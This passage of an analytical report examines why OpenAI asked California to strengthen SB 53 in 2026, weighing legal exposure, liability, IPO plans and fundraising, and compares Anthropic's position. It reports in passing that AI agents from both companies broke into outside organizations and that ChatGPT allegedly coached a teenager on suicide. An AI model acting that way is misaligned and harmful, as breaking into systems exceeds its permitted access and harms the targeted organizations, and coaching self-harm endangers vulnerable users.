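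Legal exposure explains the request less well. California's attorney general announced his investigation in August, so OpenAI could have anticipated legal trouble, although his subpoena and lawsuit came later. But a new duty would ordinarily apply only to future conduct, so it would not have protected the company from claims about July. Asking the state to require monitoring also drew attention to a weakness that the attorney general later sued over, so a company thinking only about that case might have preferred to say nothing.

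Liability probably mattered more to OpenAI's work on the chatbot law, Adam's Law, than to its change of position on SB 53. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him on how to do it. The law's liability rules gave OpenAI a direct interest in its wording. Forlini treated the negotiations over that law as evidence of the company's new state strategy, but they do little to explain why OpenAI wanted changes to SB 53.

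OpenAI also had investors to think about. It confidentially filed plans for a stock market listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors in a newly listed company would probably prefer predictable rules, and they certainly wouldn't want its models to attack other businesses. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that the August request could help reassure them.

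No direct evidence connects the listing to the request. Three weeks afterwards, Altman ruled out going public in 2026. He said OpenAI had a lot to do first, including on safety, alignment and how industry and governments could work together, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Altman gave safety as one reason to delay the listing, which counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted a stronger law in order to list quickly, though the company could still have been preparing for a later date.

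By December, OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money privately, but that can't have caused the request it made in August. It was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at a minimum of $1.4 trillion in September, because investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The September statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in which he and two other state lawmakers called the agents' behavior "alarming", also came too late to have caused the request.

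### How Anthropic's position compares

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, ten months before it disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organizations, so an incident like OpenAI's does not explain its position. The legislature had not yet held its final votes, so the endorsement could still help the bill, whereas OpenAI made its request when little time was left to act on it. But Anthropic waited until lawmakers had made their deepest cuts to the bill, so its endorsement is not evidence that it would have accepted the stronger July version.

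Anthropic had competitive reasons for supporting SB 53 and openly stated one of them, the worry that competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety. It already largely followed the rules it was supporting, as OpenAI did a year later. If that proved OpenAI wanted protection from competitors, it would prove the same about Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that companies find it easier to support a rule when they have already done the work to comply with it.

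Anthropic does not accept every rule that lawmakers propose either. Forlini reported that it took part in the talks over Adam's Law and negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18.

Comparing how OpenAI and Anthropic reacted to their 2026 incidents helps test OpenAI's own explanation. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models, but only OpenAI responded by asking California to change SB 53. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that in early September, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were instead arguing that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks without a competitive "race to the bottom". Anthropic was not rejecting regulation, and OpenAI also called for industry standards that month.

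Anthropic confidentially filed plans for a stock market listing a week before OpenAI did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*, so listing plans don't explain the difference either. OpenAI's attack had drawn a legislative hearing and intense publicity, which put the company under more pressure to respond. OpenAI had also spent months telling states which frontier safety laws to pass, so when the attack exposed a gap in California's law, it could propose a fix through its existing lobbying campaign.
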